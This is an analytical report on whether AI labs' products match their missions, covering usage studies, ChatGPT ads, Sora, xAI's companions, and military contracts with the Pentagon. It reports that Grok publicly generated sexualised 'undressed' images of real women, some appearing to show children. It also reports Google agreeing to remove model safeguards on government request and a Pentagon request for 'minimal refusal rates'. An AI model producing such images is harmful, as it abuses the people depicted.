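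Of the labs' stated purposes, education is the one that actual use matches best. Tutoring and teaching made up a tenth of ChatGPT messages, and education about an eighth of Claude's in 2025. These figures do not measure whether the students learned anything. In Anthropic's June data, coursework conversations produced documents and reports about as often as explanations (21 per cent against 20). A report might be a study aid or homework that the student didn't write.

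Health uses are harder to identify. OpenAI's classifier has a single label for "health, fitness, beauty or self-care", which covers questions about both chemotherapy and face cream, and the public figures include that label in practical guidance. There is no label for curing disease, and one would be hard to define, because a new drug takes years of laboratory work and clinical trials, and any contribution from a chatbot would be a few messages near the start.

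Scientific research has no label either. OpenAI's list has 24 topics, including cooking and fiction, but a biologist's messages would be spread across data analysis, programming, editing and several others. Even with a label, a rare use would barely appear in the data. In the first release of its regular data, OpenAI classified 100,000 messages a month. A use that accounted for one message in 100,000 would appear about once in each month's sample, even though people would be sending 180,000 such messages a week out of a total of 18 billion.

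In the autumn of 2026, three labs published studies of how scientists use AI. Anthropic's *How scientists use Claude* (2026) covers 207,000 research sessions. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Study Finds Claude Research Use Centers on Data Analysis* (2026) reported that data analysis was the largest use, at 33.7 per cent of sessions in the chat app and 48.1 per cent in Claude Code, compared with an estimated 27.6 per cent of researchers' working time. Writing came second in the chat app, at 32 per cent. The researchers Anthropic surveyed thought that coming up with ideas and gathering data mattered more to their results, but they used Claude much less for these.

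OpenAI's *Science at the Frontier* (Liao, Shan and Chatterji, 2026) analysed over half a million messages from 1,819 scientists on a ChatGPT plan for academic researchers. Reading and writing accounted for over half of the average scientist's scientific messages. Sixty-eight per cent of the scientists had used ChatGPT to develop research ideas, though this figure includes anyone who did so even once a month. Scientists often asked ChatGPT to propose a direction when they were looking for one, but when they were working on a specific question, they usually supplied it themselves and asked for criticism.

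Scientists report large gains from AI. *AI in Science* (Codreanu, Imas and colleagues, 2026) combined 15 million interactions with Google's Gemini, an inventory of over 2,600 specialised scientific models and a survey of more than 600 scientists. Respondents said that AI saved them nearly seven hours a week, most of which they spent on more research. They also reported a growing backlog of untested hypotheses and a substantial need to check AI output. If experiments are the slow step, producing hypotheses faster mainly lengthens the backlog. Anthropic's economists allowed for a similar limit in their scenarios of the future, which they did not offer as forecasts. According to PyTorchKR's *Anthropic, 과학 연구 세션 20만건 분석 보고서* (2026), output in statistics and computer science roughly doubles in these scenarios with current AI, and rises up to 15- or 16-fold if AI takes over every step that is not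 physical.

Codreanu and colleagues also found that scientists use chatbots for general analysis, code and manuscripts, and specialised models for predictions within a field. Google DeepMind's AlphaFold, for example, predicts the shapes of proteins. A study of chatbot messages therefore misses some of the best evidence for the labs' claims about medicine. But that evidence is for a rather different product, and AlphaFold's success doesn't show that selling a general chatbot brings cures any closer.

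General models produce new science. In *Claude-shaped science*, the physicist Matthew Schwartz (2026) describes how he stopped steering Claude towards his own problems and let it look for ones that suited it. The result was BootLoops, a toolkit for exact calculations that he has since applied with specialists in other fields. Claude found connections to ecology, population genetics and a dozen other subjects. Many were correct but of little scientific interest until the specialists redirected the work. Schwartz also points to AI models that have solved longstanding problems, including an OpenAI model that disproved a conjecture in discrete geometry. He adds that academic scientists who try the tools in their own work often feel a disconnect from these advances.

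The labs are building products for those scientists too. OpenAI released GPT-Rosalind, a model for drug discovery and other research, in April 2026, and Anthropic released Claude Science in June (*Claude Science, an AI workbench for scientists, is now available*, 2026). Three researchers who tried Claude Science told The Scientist that they would keep using it, but one, Lecoq, wanted it to assess papers more critically.

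This evidence shows that the talk of scientific discovery isn't empty, but discovery is still far from the main use of the labs' systems. A lab could reply that the mix of messages is irrelevant, since one cure would outweigh any number of recipes and the people asking for recipes help pay for the research. That argument is reasonable, but it needs evidence about where the money goes, which usage studies don't contain. OpenAI's *How ChatGPT adoption has expanded* (2026) makes a much easier argument. It presents people's everyday use of ChatGPT, which would include asking for recipes, as "how AI is benefiting a large swath of humanity".

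### Who is missing, and who does the counting

OpenAI's figures cover only individual accounts. In *Signals individual data* (2026), last updated in October, OpenAI acknowledges that leaving out Codex and its business customers probably makes business and technical use look smaller than it is. The gap is large. OpenAI's *ChatGPT usage and adoption patterns at work* (2026) reports that over a quarter of American workers say they use ChatGPT for their jobs. Some of them use personal accounts, but others use accounts their employers pay for. Anthropic publishes some data on its API, but it is often hard to tell from API logs what product the calls are for. Any sample of consumer accounts would also leave out classified government work and the companion apps that other firms sell.

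The labs also use their own models heavily. *How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026) found that by August 2026, interactive AI agents at the company were working six hours for every hour that an employee worked. A lab that uses AI to write code and close sales is using it to grow its own business, and the consumer studies do not cover this use.

Almost all of this evidence comes from the companies. OpenAI employed or paid every author of its study of scientists, and Google's economists led the study of Gemini. There is little sign that the companies hid unwelcome results. OpenAI reported that most use is unrelated to work, and Anthropic reported that scientists seldom use Claude for what they consider most important. The companies' influence lies more in which questions they ask and how they present the answers. *From asking to doing*, for instance,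 sounds like a change over time, but its main figure is that people are more than twice as likely to ask ChatGPT to produce something at work as during leisure. Chatterji and colleagues had found the opposite trend in the year to July 2025, when requests for information grew faster than requests to produce something.

In August 2026, Anthropic acknowledged that data on real use is "concentrated in a handful of labs", that these labs often analyse it to answer their own questions, and that the public alternatives skew towards casual use. It had let three outside groups, from Stanford, Oxford and the AI evaluation nonprofit METR, design and run their own studies on Claude data, and the count of consequential tasks came from that pilot. The groups worked through Anthropic's own analysis tool, and Anthropic chose whom to admit, so the pilot was some way short of an audit. But the outsiders chose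 what to study, and they chose the stakes of use, which the regular usage figures do not measure.

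## Do advertising, companions and video apps serve the labs' missions?

A lab's decision to release a product is better evidence of its priorities than usage studies, which record what people do with the product afterward. From mid-2025, OpenAI, xAI and Meta launched or announced several products that critics called departures from their missions: ads in ChatGPT, the Sora video app, erotic chats, flirtatious companion characters and a feed of AI-made videos. Anthropic publicly promised to keep ads out of Claude. None of the missions forbids these products, so the argument is mostly about whether they help achieve the missions.

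### Advertising in ChatGPT

At Harvard in May 2024, Sam Altman said that he hated ads, that he found "ads plus AI" "uniquely unsettling" and that he thought of ads as "a last resort for us", according to the marketing blog SmarterX. He objected to ads because he thought they set a company's incentives against its users'. Tubefilter's *OpenAI's CEO said ads were a "last resort" business model* (2026) reports that he preferred to have rich subscribers pay for everyone else's free access.

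Sam Altman never promised that OpenAI would do without ads. In 2023 he told US legislators that the company would not rule them out, according to B&T's *AI Has Put World In Danger, But We Might Take Ads*. In March 2025 he said that other ways of making money ranked above ads, such as a 2 per cent fee on purchases people found through ChatGPT. By that October he was saying that Instagram's ads had made him think "maybe ads don't always suck". Search Engine Land's *Sam Altman's ChatGPT pivot* lists these remarks in order.

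OpenAI announced the ads on 16 January 2026 and launched them in the United States in February for adults on the free plan and the $8-a-month Go plan. OpenAI's *Our approach to advertising and expanding access to ChatGPT* (2026) lists "mission alignment" as the first of five principles for ads and says that ads will make AI more accessible. Sarah Friar, OpenAI's chief financial officer, defended the decision at Davos a few days after the announcement, saying that the company was building AGI for everyone and not just for "humanity who can pay", according to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI CFO Defends Ads in ChatGPT as 'Strong Business Model'* (2026).

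The January announcement suggests that advertising was not a last resort for OpenAI. It described the company's subscription and enterprise businesses as "already strong" and presented ads as part of a diverse revenue model, which is not how a company that had run out of alternatives would normally describe them. OpenAI certainly needed money, though. *OpenAI's New Business Model* (2026), from the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, cites internal documents, obtained by The Information, that projected a loss of $14 billion by the end of 2026. *People want to use a lot of AI*, from Tom's Guide, cites a Financial Times report that only about 5 per cent of users paid and that they supplied about 70 per cent of revenue.

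The ads business grew quickly, and OpenAI loosened several of its early limits.

| | January and February 2026 | By late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Influence on answers | None | None |
| Placement | Below ChatGPT's answers | Also tested while ChatGPT generates an image |
| Health and politics | No ads near either during the test | Medical advice no longer blocked by default; mental and personal health and politics still excluded |
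| What advertisers learn | Totals such as views and clicks | Also whether people who saw an ad went on to buy |
| Countries | United States | More than 80 |

The health rule changed in April, when OpenAI stopped blocking ads by default in conversations about medical, legal and financial advice. Southern (2026), in *OpenAI Allows Some Health & Finance Ads In ChatGPT*, reported tests in which ads appeared on about 29 per cent of commercial healthcare prompts. These prompts came from people who might be shopping, so the figure doesn't apply to health questions in general. According to Search Engine Journal, OpenAI also vets advertisers in health care, finance and law individually. Readers of the January post would have expected no ads near health topics unless they noticed that the sentence stating the rule began "During our test".

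John Battelle, who has written about search engines for decades, had pointed to this kind of gap the day after the launch. His *First Look at OpenAI Ads* (2026) compared OpenAI's pledges with those of Google and Facebook and noted that OpenAI reserved the right to add "formats, objectives and buying models". Ara's *The danger of advertising in ChatGPT* (2025) draws a longer parallel with a 1998 paper in which Google's founders argued that search engines funded by advertising would favour advertisers over users.

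OpenAI has kept its promise about answers, as far as its own account of the system shows. It selects ads separately from the software that writes replies, so the ads don't change what ChatGPT tells people. But OpenAI's models do process what people say for advertising. *OpenAI Keeps ChatGPT Ads Outside Its Answer Generation System* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports that OpenAI further trained a language model to interpret chats and nominate ads for them. Another system judges whether a conversation is too emotionally vulnerable for an ad, according to *OpenAI is putting ads inside ChatGPT's image generation* (Constantin, 2026).

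There is little independent evidence about how users have reacted to the ads. In March, OpenAI's *Testing ads in ChatGPT* (2026) reported "no impact on consumer trust metrics" and said that few people dismissed the ads, but OpenAI chose the metrics. Outsiders should be able to check more from January 2027, when EU law will require OpenAI to keep a public record of its ads, including how advertisers targeted them and how many people they reached.

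On 31 August, OpenAI said ads were earning $1 billion a year at their current rate. By early December, Friar said the rate had risen from $2 billion before the holidays to $3 billion after the Cyber Monday sales, according to EconoTimes' *Sarah Friar Says ChatGPT Ads Reached $3 Billion Annualized Run Rate* (2026). Such rates project a short period over a full year, so the holiday figure probably overstates what OpenAI will earn from ads. Even $3 billion would be about 6 per cent of OpenAI's total annualised revenue, which The Wall Street Journal put at about $50 billion at the end of November.

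### Anthropic's promise

In February 2026, as OpenAI was preparing to launch ads, Anthropic promised that Claude would stay free of them, with no sponsored links beside conversations and no advertiser influence on answers. Anthropic's *Claude is a space to think* gives the example of a user who mentions trouble sleeping. An assistant without ads would look for the likely cause, whereas one with ads would also have a reason to look for something to sell.

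OpenAI's separation of ads from answers meets that objection, at least in theory. Anthropic's other objection is harder to meet. Even separate ads reward a company for keeping people in the app, although the most useful conversation may be short. OpenAI says it does not optimise for time spent in ChatGPT, but it earns more from ads when people have more conversations, and the people who must resist that incentive also have revenue targets. Anthropic argued that such incentives tend to expand over time, as they had in other ad-funded products, and OpenAI's rule changes since then fit that prediction fairly well.

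The promise was still on Anthropic's website in October 2026, though Anthropic says it will be "transparent about our reasons" if it has to revisit the policy. The promise was also good marketing. Tangermann's *Sam Altman Is Spiraling* recounts how Anthropic ran Super Bowl commercials mocking ads in chatbots, and how Altman called them funny before complaining at length that they were unfair. His main complaint was that Anthropic "serves an expensive product to rich people".

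He had a point about the cost of the promise. Anthropic gave up much less revenue by refusing ads than OpenAI would have, because it earns most of its money from businesses and has far fewer free users to support. The refusal is therefore weak evidence that a mission is guiding the company. Outsiders can still check whether Anthropic keeps the promise, since a single sponsored link in Claude would break it.

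### Sora and the adult mode

OpenAI released the Sora app in September 2025. It looked like TikTok, except that AI generated every video, and users could scan their faces and put themselves or their friends into the clips. Michigan Public's *OpenAI pulls the plug on Sora, the viral AI video app* (2026) describes the app as an attempt to win some of the attention, and possibly the ad money, that goes to short videos.

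OpenAI had already argued that releasing products early gives institutions time to react. Fortune (2024) reported that Altman told an audience that year that OpenAI would not be a good neighbour if it built AGI "in a basement" while the world walked along blindfolded. That is a fair reason to let people see what AI video can do, and perhaps even to publish the model with a warning, but it doesn't explain why OpenAI added a feed to scroll through.

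Altman also defended Sora on the grounds of creativity. In Stratechery's *An Interview with OpenAI CEO Sam Altman About DevDay*, recorded in October 2025, he said that about 30 per cent of Sora's active users in its first days were making videos, far more than on an ordinary video platform, and that this was why he had not expected a "mindless slop feed". He also called Sora "mostly an entertainment product". He admitted that much of its use was people making jokes for a handful of friends, and that advertising could never cover the cost of generating those videos.

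Sora downloads peaked at about 3.3 million in November, according to iAfrica. OpenAI announced in March 2026 that it was closing Sora. It shut down the app on 26 April and set 24 September as the API's last day, according to OpenAI's *What to know about the Sora discontinuation*. *OpenAI shuts down Sora video generator* (Field, 2026) reported that the company also abandoned a $1 billion deal with Disney and its plans to put video generation inside ChatGPT.

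An OpenAI spokesperson attributed Sora's closure to focus and growing demand for computing power, and said the researchers would continue to work on simulating the physical world for robotics, according to Engadget's *OpenAI is shutting down its Sora video generation app*. The company did not say that Sora had strayed from the mission. Axios' *OpenAI to discontinue Sora video app* (2026) reported that OpenAI was putting capital, chips and enterprise products ahead of experimental bets as competition grew. *OpenAI Exits Video Generation* cites a Wall Street Journal report that the resources would go to more profitable investments. This suggests that OpenAI closed Sora because it was a poor use of scarce chips, and would probably have kept it running if it had made money.

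OpenAI planned to allow adult content in ChatGPT but never launched it. In August 2025 an interviewer asked Altman for a decision that was good for the world but bad for OpenAI's growth, and he answered that the company had not put a "sex bot avatar" in ChatGPT. Two months later he announced that verified adults would be able to have erotic conversations with ChatGPT from December. Erotic text is different from an avatar, so the statements are compatible, but the announcement made what had sounded like a principle look like a decision about one product feature. Altman defended the plan by saying that OpenAI should treat adults like adults and was not "the elected moral police of the world".

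That defence relies on personal freedom and doesn't mention research funding. Personal freedom fits a mission of helping people do what they want much better than one of sharing the benefits of AGI. OpenAI postponed the feature into 2026, and the Financial Times reported in March that it had shelved the plan indefinitely.

### Companions at xAI and a feed at Meta

xAI went further. In July 2025, two years after Elon Musk had said that its goal was to understand the universe, it added companions to its chatbot Grok. These are animated characters that talk with a user and remember the relationship. The best known is Ani, a young woman drawn in the style of Japanese animation, who flirts and becomes more sexually explicit as the user raises her affection score. Musk predicted that the companions would increase the birth rate. He has not offered an account of what they contribute to physics.

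A month later xAI released an image and video generator with a "spicy" setting. Around the new year, users of X, Musk's social network, began replying to photographs of women by asking Grok to undress them or put them in bikinis, and Grok posted the results publicly. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, estimated from a sample that Grok had produced about 3 million sexualised images in 11 days, including about 23,000 that appeared to show children.

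Musk accused critics of looking for an excuse for censorship, and said that users who made illegal images would face the same consequences as if they had uploaded them. xAI's first restriction, on 9 January 2026, limited image generation on X to paying subscribers, who could still use it to harass women for several more days. The following week, X said it would stop Grok from editing pictures of real people to show them in revealing clothes. By the end of the month, regulators in Britain, the European Union and California had opened investigations, and Indonesia and Malaysia had temporarily blocked Grok.

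The scandal is better described as a failure to prevent foreseeable abuse than as a broken mission statement, since the aim of understanding the universe neither forbade the images nor called for them. But that aim was no help to anyone inside xAI who wanted to argue against a "spicy" setting. A legal purpose that mentioned society might have helped, but xAI had dropped its own in 2024.

Meta's case is milder. In September 2025 it launched Vibes, a feed of short AI-generated videos in its Meta AI app, which users can remix and post to Instagram or Facebook. Many people who replied to Mark Zuckerberg's announcement called it slop. In his July 2025 letter on personal superintelligence, Zuckerberg had predicted that people would spend less time on productivity software and more time "creating and connecting". Vibes fits that prediction, though it is a minor product compared with the superintelligence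 the letter describes. In February 2026 Meta began testing it as a separate app.

Advertising pays for Meta's AI research, as in OpenAI's defence, but Meta's AI now also supplies material for its advertising business. Zuckerberg told investors in October 2025 that AI-generated videos would become a third major source of content for Meta's feeds, after posts from friends and from professional creators. From December 2025, Meta also used people's conversations with its AI in most countries to choose which ads and posts to show them. Meta never claimed to be a research lab that had reluctantly taken up advertising, though a critic could say its practices show where ad-funded AI ends up.

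### Does the revenue serve the mission?

Altman gave the main defence of such products soon after Sora's launch, when a critic on X contrasted his talk of curing cancer with a feed of AI videos. He replied that OpenAI mostly needed capital to build AI that could do science, that almost all of its research effort went towards AGI, and that it was nice to make people smile and hopefully earn some money along the way.

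1. The mission depends on frontier research, which is extremely expensive.
2. Popular products bring in revenue that can pay for it.
3. A popular product therefore serves the mission, even if it does nothing for science or health itself.

The first step is easy to accept for anyone who thinks OpenAI should be at the frontier. By January 2026 the company faced spending commitments of about $1.4 trillion over eight years, mostly for data centres. Altman told Stratechery that he expected revenue to pay for OpenAI's infrastructure deals.

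The second step depends on the product. Revenue helps research only if it exceeds the product's costs, including the chips that researchers could otherwise have used. By that standard Sora failed, and OpenAI was right to close it. Ads do much better, because ChatGPT already has the users and a sponsored link costs little to show. But ad revenue of $3 billion a year would cover less than 2 per cent of the commitments, which average $175 billion a year. It amounts to about $2.50 a year for each of the 1.2 billion people who use ChatGPT each week. Both numbers could rise a great deal, since the ad business is less than a year old.

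The last step would justify too much. If revenue were enough to make a product serve the mission, then a casino would serve it too, as would Ani or the images of undressed women that xAI briefly kept for subscribers. The argument needs a limit based on something other than revenue. OpenAI has some limits of this kind. It says that it will never sell users' data to advertisers or let ads influence answers, and it has kept ads out of the accounts of people it believes to be under 18. OpenAI gives up advertising revenue with each of these limits. Its limit on health was weaker, because OpenAI relaxed it within three months of the launch.

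OpenAI has been much vaguer about its products as a whole. Asked by Stratechery's interviewer what he said no to, Altman answered that he would like to build dozens of products, but that OpenAI tried to do only the few that would matter most. That is a sensible way to run a company, but it means that OpenAI rejects products for lack of time or chips, so his answer doesn't show which profitable products it would turn down if it had chips to spare. Altman's best example of such a product was the "sex bot avatar", which became a much weaker example within two months.

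Products also change what a lab works on. OpenAI acknowledged this in 2019, when it wrote that building a product would mean changing its focus. Its ads have since required a model specially trained to choose them and another system to judge users' emotional state, and the people who built these could have worked on something else. Sora is a less clear example, because its researchers had reasons to simulate the physical world before the app existed and continued that work after it closed. Altman's statement that almost all research effort goes towards AGI would largely answer the objection if OpenAI published figures to support it. Without them, readers can only guess how much of the work on memory, personality and image generation a lab would do if it did not need users to keep returning.

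Altman once said he expected to fund OpenAI by doing exceptional things like curing diseases, not by booking hotels, Search Engine Journal reported. The January announcement included a sample ad for holiday cottages in Santa Fe.

### Free access as a benefit in itself

OpenAI's argument about access is stronger than its argument about research. If its mission is to benefit all of humanity, giving a capable assistant to a billion people who can't or won't pay is part of that mission, whatever happens to the profits. Tutoring and practical advice are among the most common uses of ChatGPT, and a student in a poor country gains more from a free account with ads than from a subscription she can't afford. Anthropic partly concedes this by calling wider access to Claude central to its own mission, but instead of running ads it offers discounts for nonprofits and training for teachers, which reach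 far fewer people.

This reply applies well to ChatGPT, but much less to Sora, and less still to a companion that xAI first sold to subscribers. It also doesn't fully explain the ads on Go, whose users already pay. OpenAI could plausibly say that the ads keep Go's price low, but Friar's line about humanity who can't pay doesn't quite fit those users.

The benefit of the ads also depends on what free users would have had without them. ChatGPT was free for more than three years before ads arrived. OpenAI's more careful claim in January was that ads would let people use its tools "with fewer usage limits or without having to pay", so part of the benefit is a larger free allowance. *ChatGPT-Werbung* (Cornelißen, 2026) found similar evidence in OpenAI's European privacy policy, which lists an option for using ChatGPT without ads or payment, but "with additional restrictions" that the policy does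 not describe. If those restrictions are slight, the ads give free users very little, but if they are severe, OpenAI has a good case that the ads pay for access, and it could make that case by publishing the limits with and without ads.

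## How did labs that once ruled out military work come to sell to armed forces?

Some of the labs had explicitly ruled out military work. Google said in 2018 that it would not build AI for weapons. OpenAI banned customers from using its models for "military and warfare", and Meta put a similar ban in the licence terms of Llama, its family of downloadable models. By May 2026 Google and OpenAI were supplying AI for the Pentagon's classified networks, and Meta had opened Llama to American defence agencies and their contractors.

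A company breaks a promise if it sells to an army while its own rules forbid it, but not if it repeals the rule first. People who relied on the old promise may still feel just as misled in the second case.

| Company | What it had ruled out | How the rule changed | Main military work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google | AI for weapons, and surveillance that violates international norms (from June 2018) | Dropped both exclusions in February 2025 | Project Maven, 2017–2019; Pentagon prototypes from July 2025; classified networks from April 2026 |
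| OpenAI | "Military and warfare", and weapons development | Dropped the military ban in January 2024, kept a ban on weapons | Anduril from December 2024; Pentagon prototypes from mid-2025; classified networks from February 2026 |
| Meta | Military uses of Llama | Exempted US defence users in November 2024 | Llama, mostly through contractors, from November 2024 |

### Google and DeepMind

DeepMind's leaders set the earliest and strictest of these limits. When Google bought the London lab in 2014, they made the company promise never to use their AI for military or surveillance purposes, TIME reported a decade later. They also hoped an independent ethics board would govern Google's use of the technology, but the board met only once, and Google soon replaced it with company-wide AI Principles. These loosened DeepMind's limits because they ruled out weapons but not military customers, though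 outsiders generally saw them as a new restriction on Google.

Google wrote the principles because of Project Maven, a Pentagon programme that used AI to interpret drone footage to help the military choose targets. Google had won the work in September 2017 through the contractor ECS Federal, and journalists revealed the contract the following March. *Google Renounces AI Work on Weapons* (Castelino, 2018) reports that about 4,000 employees signed a letter saying that "Google should not be in the business of war", and that a dozen resigned. On 1 June 2018 Diane Greene, who ran Google's cloud business, told staff that the company would not renew the contract.

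The Intercept (2018) reported that Google would keep working on Maven until the contract ended in March 2019, and that it had not promised to refuse other military AI work. Executives had played Maven down as a $9 million contract, while the company expected it to grow to $250 million a year. Google gave up this substantial revenue because its staff protested; it had no written rule against the work when it took the contract. The Pentagon continued Maven with other suppliers, and the project grew.

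The new principles may themselves have contributed to Google's decision that October to drop out of the bidding for a $10 billion Pentagon cloud contract. Turner (2026), a former research scientist at the lab, credits them in *Why I Left Google DeepMind*. Google also cited them at the time, but added that parts of the contract required government certifications it didn't have.

By 2024 Google's cloud division was selling DeepMind's technology to governments and armed forces, including Israel's defence ministry. In May of that year nearly 200 people at DeepMind, about 5 per cent of the staff, signed a letter asking its leaders to cut off military users. Google replied that its main Israeli contract was not aimed at military work "relevant to weapons or intelligence services". DeepMind's chief operating officer, Lila Ibrahim, told staff in June that the lab would not design or deploy AI for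 weapons or mass surveillance, and that cloud customers had to obey Google's terms of service. But several Google workers told TIME that the company could see very little of what its government customers did. It is therefore hard to say whether Google broke its own principles that year, and Google itself may not have known.

Eight months after Ibrahim's assurance, Google deleted the exclusions on weapons and surveillance. In its announcement, *Responsible AI*, Google said it would also consider whether a project needed "bespoke research and development" or relied on general-purpose technology that was already widely available. Two later decisions fit this test rather well. In February 2026, Google withdrew from a $100 million Pentagon contest to build voice-controlled drone swarms after an internal ethics review, according to a Bloomberg report relayed by Tom's Hardware's *Google signs classified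 Pentagon AI deal*. Two months later, it agreed to let the Pentagon use Gemini, its general-purpose model, for classified work.

Google seems to have decided that it won't build weapons but will sell a model to people who might use it for weapons. This position is coherent, and makers of trucks and computers have always held it. In practice, it is much weaker than the 2018 text, because a general model can help pick targets without any custom work by Google.

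Google confirmed to Bloomberg that it had amended its Pentagon contract (*Google Signs Deal to Allow AI in Classified Military Work*, 2026). Most of what outsiders know about the terms comes from The Information, which reported that the Pentagon may use the models for "any lawful government purpose". The Next Web's *Google signs classified AI deal with the Pentagon* (2026) noted that this wording came from a single anonymous source, but Axios' *Congress stalls on military AI as Google and the Pentagon strike deal* (2026) cited a source who confirmed that the deal covered "all lawful use".

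The agreement reportedly says that Google's AI "is not intended for" and "should not be used for" domestic mass surveillance, or for autonomous weapons without appropriate human oversight. Lawyers read "should not" as a stated preference that doesn't bind the Pentagon. Google also agreed to adjust its safety settings when the government asks. Charlie Bullock, a lawyer at the research group LawAI, said Google would have to remove any safeguard in the model that stopped the government from doing something lawful (Nolan, 2026, *Employee revolt once forced Google to back off on military contracts*). By his reading, OpenAI's contract gave at least some guarantee against domestic surveillance, though OpenAI had published less of the text.

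Google's staff protested again. More than 600, including over 20 directors and vice presidents, signed a letter to Sundar Pichai, according to AFP's *600 Google staff urge CEO to reject classified military AI contract* (2026). They published it on 27 April, and Google signed the deal at four o'clock that afternoon. In 2018, a staff protest had taken less than three months to make Google give up renewing its Maven contract. A former employee who had resigned over Maven told Nolan that layoffs had since weakened the staff, that companies hoped AI might replace engineers, and that Google had shut down many of the internal mailing lists people had used to organise. Google could also point out that OpenAI and xAI had already signed.

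Some staff continued to protest. DeepMind's British employees voted to unionise (Nolan, 2026, *UK-based Google DeepMind workers vote to unionize over military AI contracts*), and an engineer, Sofia Liguori, resigned over the military contracts (Biddle, 2026, *Google DeepMind Engineer Resigns in Protest of Pentagon Contract*). It is less clear why the most senior person to leave, Google's chief scientist Jeff Dean, did so in August 2026. Dean had signed a public pledge in 2018 not to support lethal autonomous weapons, and Turner praised him for honouring it, while acknowledging that no public information connected his departure to the Pentagon. But Dean left to start a company in which Google will invest (Axios, 2026, *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis is stepping aside*), so it seems unlikely that he left in protest.

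### OpenAI and Meta

Until 10 January 2024, OpenAI's usage policy banned activities with a high risk of physical harm, and gave "weapons development" and "military and warfare" as examples. The rewritten policy told users not to harm themselves or others, with "develop or use weapons" as an example, and no longer mentioned the military. OpenAI did not announce the deletion. The Intercept reported it two days later in *OpenAI Quietly Deletes Ban on Using ChatGPT for "Military and Warfare"* (2024). The company said it had wanted to make the page clearer and more readable.

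OpenAI soon gave a better reason for the change. It was working with DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, on tools to secure open-source software, and it told Army Technology that it was unclear whether the old policy would have allowed this. The concern was fair, since a blanket ban would have covered a military hospital as well as a missile, but an exception for cyber defence would have solved the problem. OpenAI instead removed the general ban on military use. Lucy Suchman, an anthropologist who studies military technology and one of the critics The Intercept consulted, said a rule about weapons alone would let OpenAI support the systems around a weapon, such as command and control, while denying any part in the weapon's use.

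In December 2024 OpenAI announced a partnership with Anduril, an American maker of drones and other autonomous military systems, to improve technology for detecting and shooting down hostile drones. OpenAI's policy still banned developing or using weapons, and a machine that shoots down aircraft is a weapon in any ordinary sense. The company kept the ban's wording but interpreted it to allow the sale, saying that the work was defensive and would not produce systems designed to harm people. Some employees were not persuaded, and asked how OpenAI would prevent the technology from being used against aircraft with people in them.

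A month earlier, on 4 November 2024, Nick Clegg, then Meta's head of global affairs, announced that American defence and national security agencies could use Llama, as could contractors such as Lockheed Martin, Palantir and Anduril. The licence still banned military use by everyone else. Some of the first projects were routine, such as Oracle's work on aircraft maintenance documents, but Scale AI was adapting Llama to help plan operations and identify adversaries' weaknesses. Fortune (2024) found later that month that most military work with generative AI consisted of small projects and tests, many of them for office tasks.

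Three days before Clegg's announcement, Reuters had reported that researchers linked to the Chinese military had adapted an old version of Llama for intelligence work. Meta said the researchers had no permission. A licence can do little to stop someone who already has a copy of the model and is willing to break the terms, so the ban had mainly held back the contractors who obeyed it, and Meta had a reasonable case for exempting them. The episode also showed a weakness in Clegg's wider argument that spreading American open models would help the United States stay ahead of China.

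### What the Pentagon bought in July 2025

In July 2025 the Pentagon announced contracts worth up to $200 million each with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI to help the armed forces use advanced AI. The stated aim was to develop "agentic AI workflows" for national security. *Pentagon taps four commercial tech firms to expand military use of AI* (Albon, 2025) reports that the Pentagon did not specify which missions, though its technology chief, Doug Matty, mentioned warfighting, intelligence and business systems.

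In June, OpenAI had described its own award in milder terms, giving as examples health care for service members and their families, purchasing data, and cyber defence. In its notice of the award, the Pentagon mentioned both warfighting and office work. OpenAI chose the examples that best fitted its mission, though nothing in its account was false.

The contracts did not become public for another year. The Intercept's *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* (2026) describes more than 400 pages, many heavily redacted, that the outlet obtained by suing under the Freedom of Information Act. (The Intercept is also suing OpenAI over copyright.) The companies agreed to build prototypes to "improve military advantage, military utility, or enhance military decision making", for uses from logistics to warfighting. All four contracts mention refining the labs' models for intelligence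 analysis, cybersecurity and autonomous systems.

The companies also agreed to do much more than sell software. They would brief the Pentagon on how their models performed and where the technology was heading, comment on its AI strategy, forecast the risks of future models, and join its staff in tabletop exercises, which simulate a crisis on paper. Google was also to report on how America's adversaries use AI and run seminars on responsible deployment. In return, the labs could receive test data for military tasks and briefings on "operational missions and threats to inform development / release of technologies". If a lab uses the briefings this way, military needs will influence what it builds, perhaps including the models it sells to everyone else.

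Sophia Goodfriend, a Cambridge researcher who studies AI in war, told The Intercept that the contracts cast doubt on the labs' promises. Anthropic and OpenAI announced firm limits on autonomous weapons months after signing contracts that mention "autonomous systems". The phrase is not strong evidence for this doubt, because it also covers supply drones and software that defends a network, and the contracts name it only as one example of a work area. The contracts show more clearly that from July 2025 all four labs had agreed in writing to improve an army's fighting power, a purpose that none of them includes in its mission.

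OpenAI went further in February 2026, when it agreed to supply models for classified networks. An amended contract dated 27 February provides for OpenAI engineers to work inside the military and allows the Pentagon to send them to "warfighting support settings", including combatant commands. It also has a section called "System Oversight", which the government redacted completely. The papers released on Google and xAI have no such section, but the government had not yet handed over those companies' agreements for classified work, which may contain one.

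### "Minimal refusal rates"

In one of the released documents, the Pentagon asks for a version of OpenAI's technology with "minimal refusal rates", meaning a model that declines almost no requests. *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No* (Biddle, 2026) reports that the clause appears in an updated contract numbered P00003. A separate document, signed by OpenAI and the government on 6 February 2026, records that they had agreed on an expanded version of P00003.

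OpenAI's spokesman, Nate Evans, said the document was a Pentagon draft, that OpenAI had rejected the clause, and that the signed contract doesn't contain it. The Pentagon also calls the document a draft. But The Intercept had asked only for final contracts, and nothing on the page marks it as a draft. A Justice Department lawyer representing the Pentagon first confirmed it was the signed version. Hours later, after The Intercept had contacted OpenAI, the lawyer withdrew the confirmation and said the Pentagon needed more time to look into it. A Pentagon official then suggested there might be "some stray voltage or wires crossing" between the released papers and the real contract.

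OpenAI's account is possible. If the draft and the final text had the same number, a records officer could easily have sent the wrong one, and a lawyer who had taken no part in the negotiations could have vouched for it. The signed paper of 6 February shows that the two sides had agreed on some text, but not which text. Still, a government lawyer answered a direct question and backed away from that answer only after the company had heard about it. The government could settle the matter by releasing the signed P00003 without redacting that paragraph.

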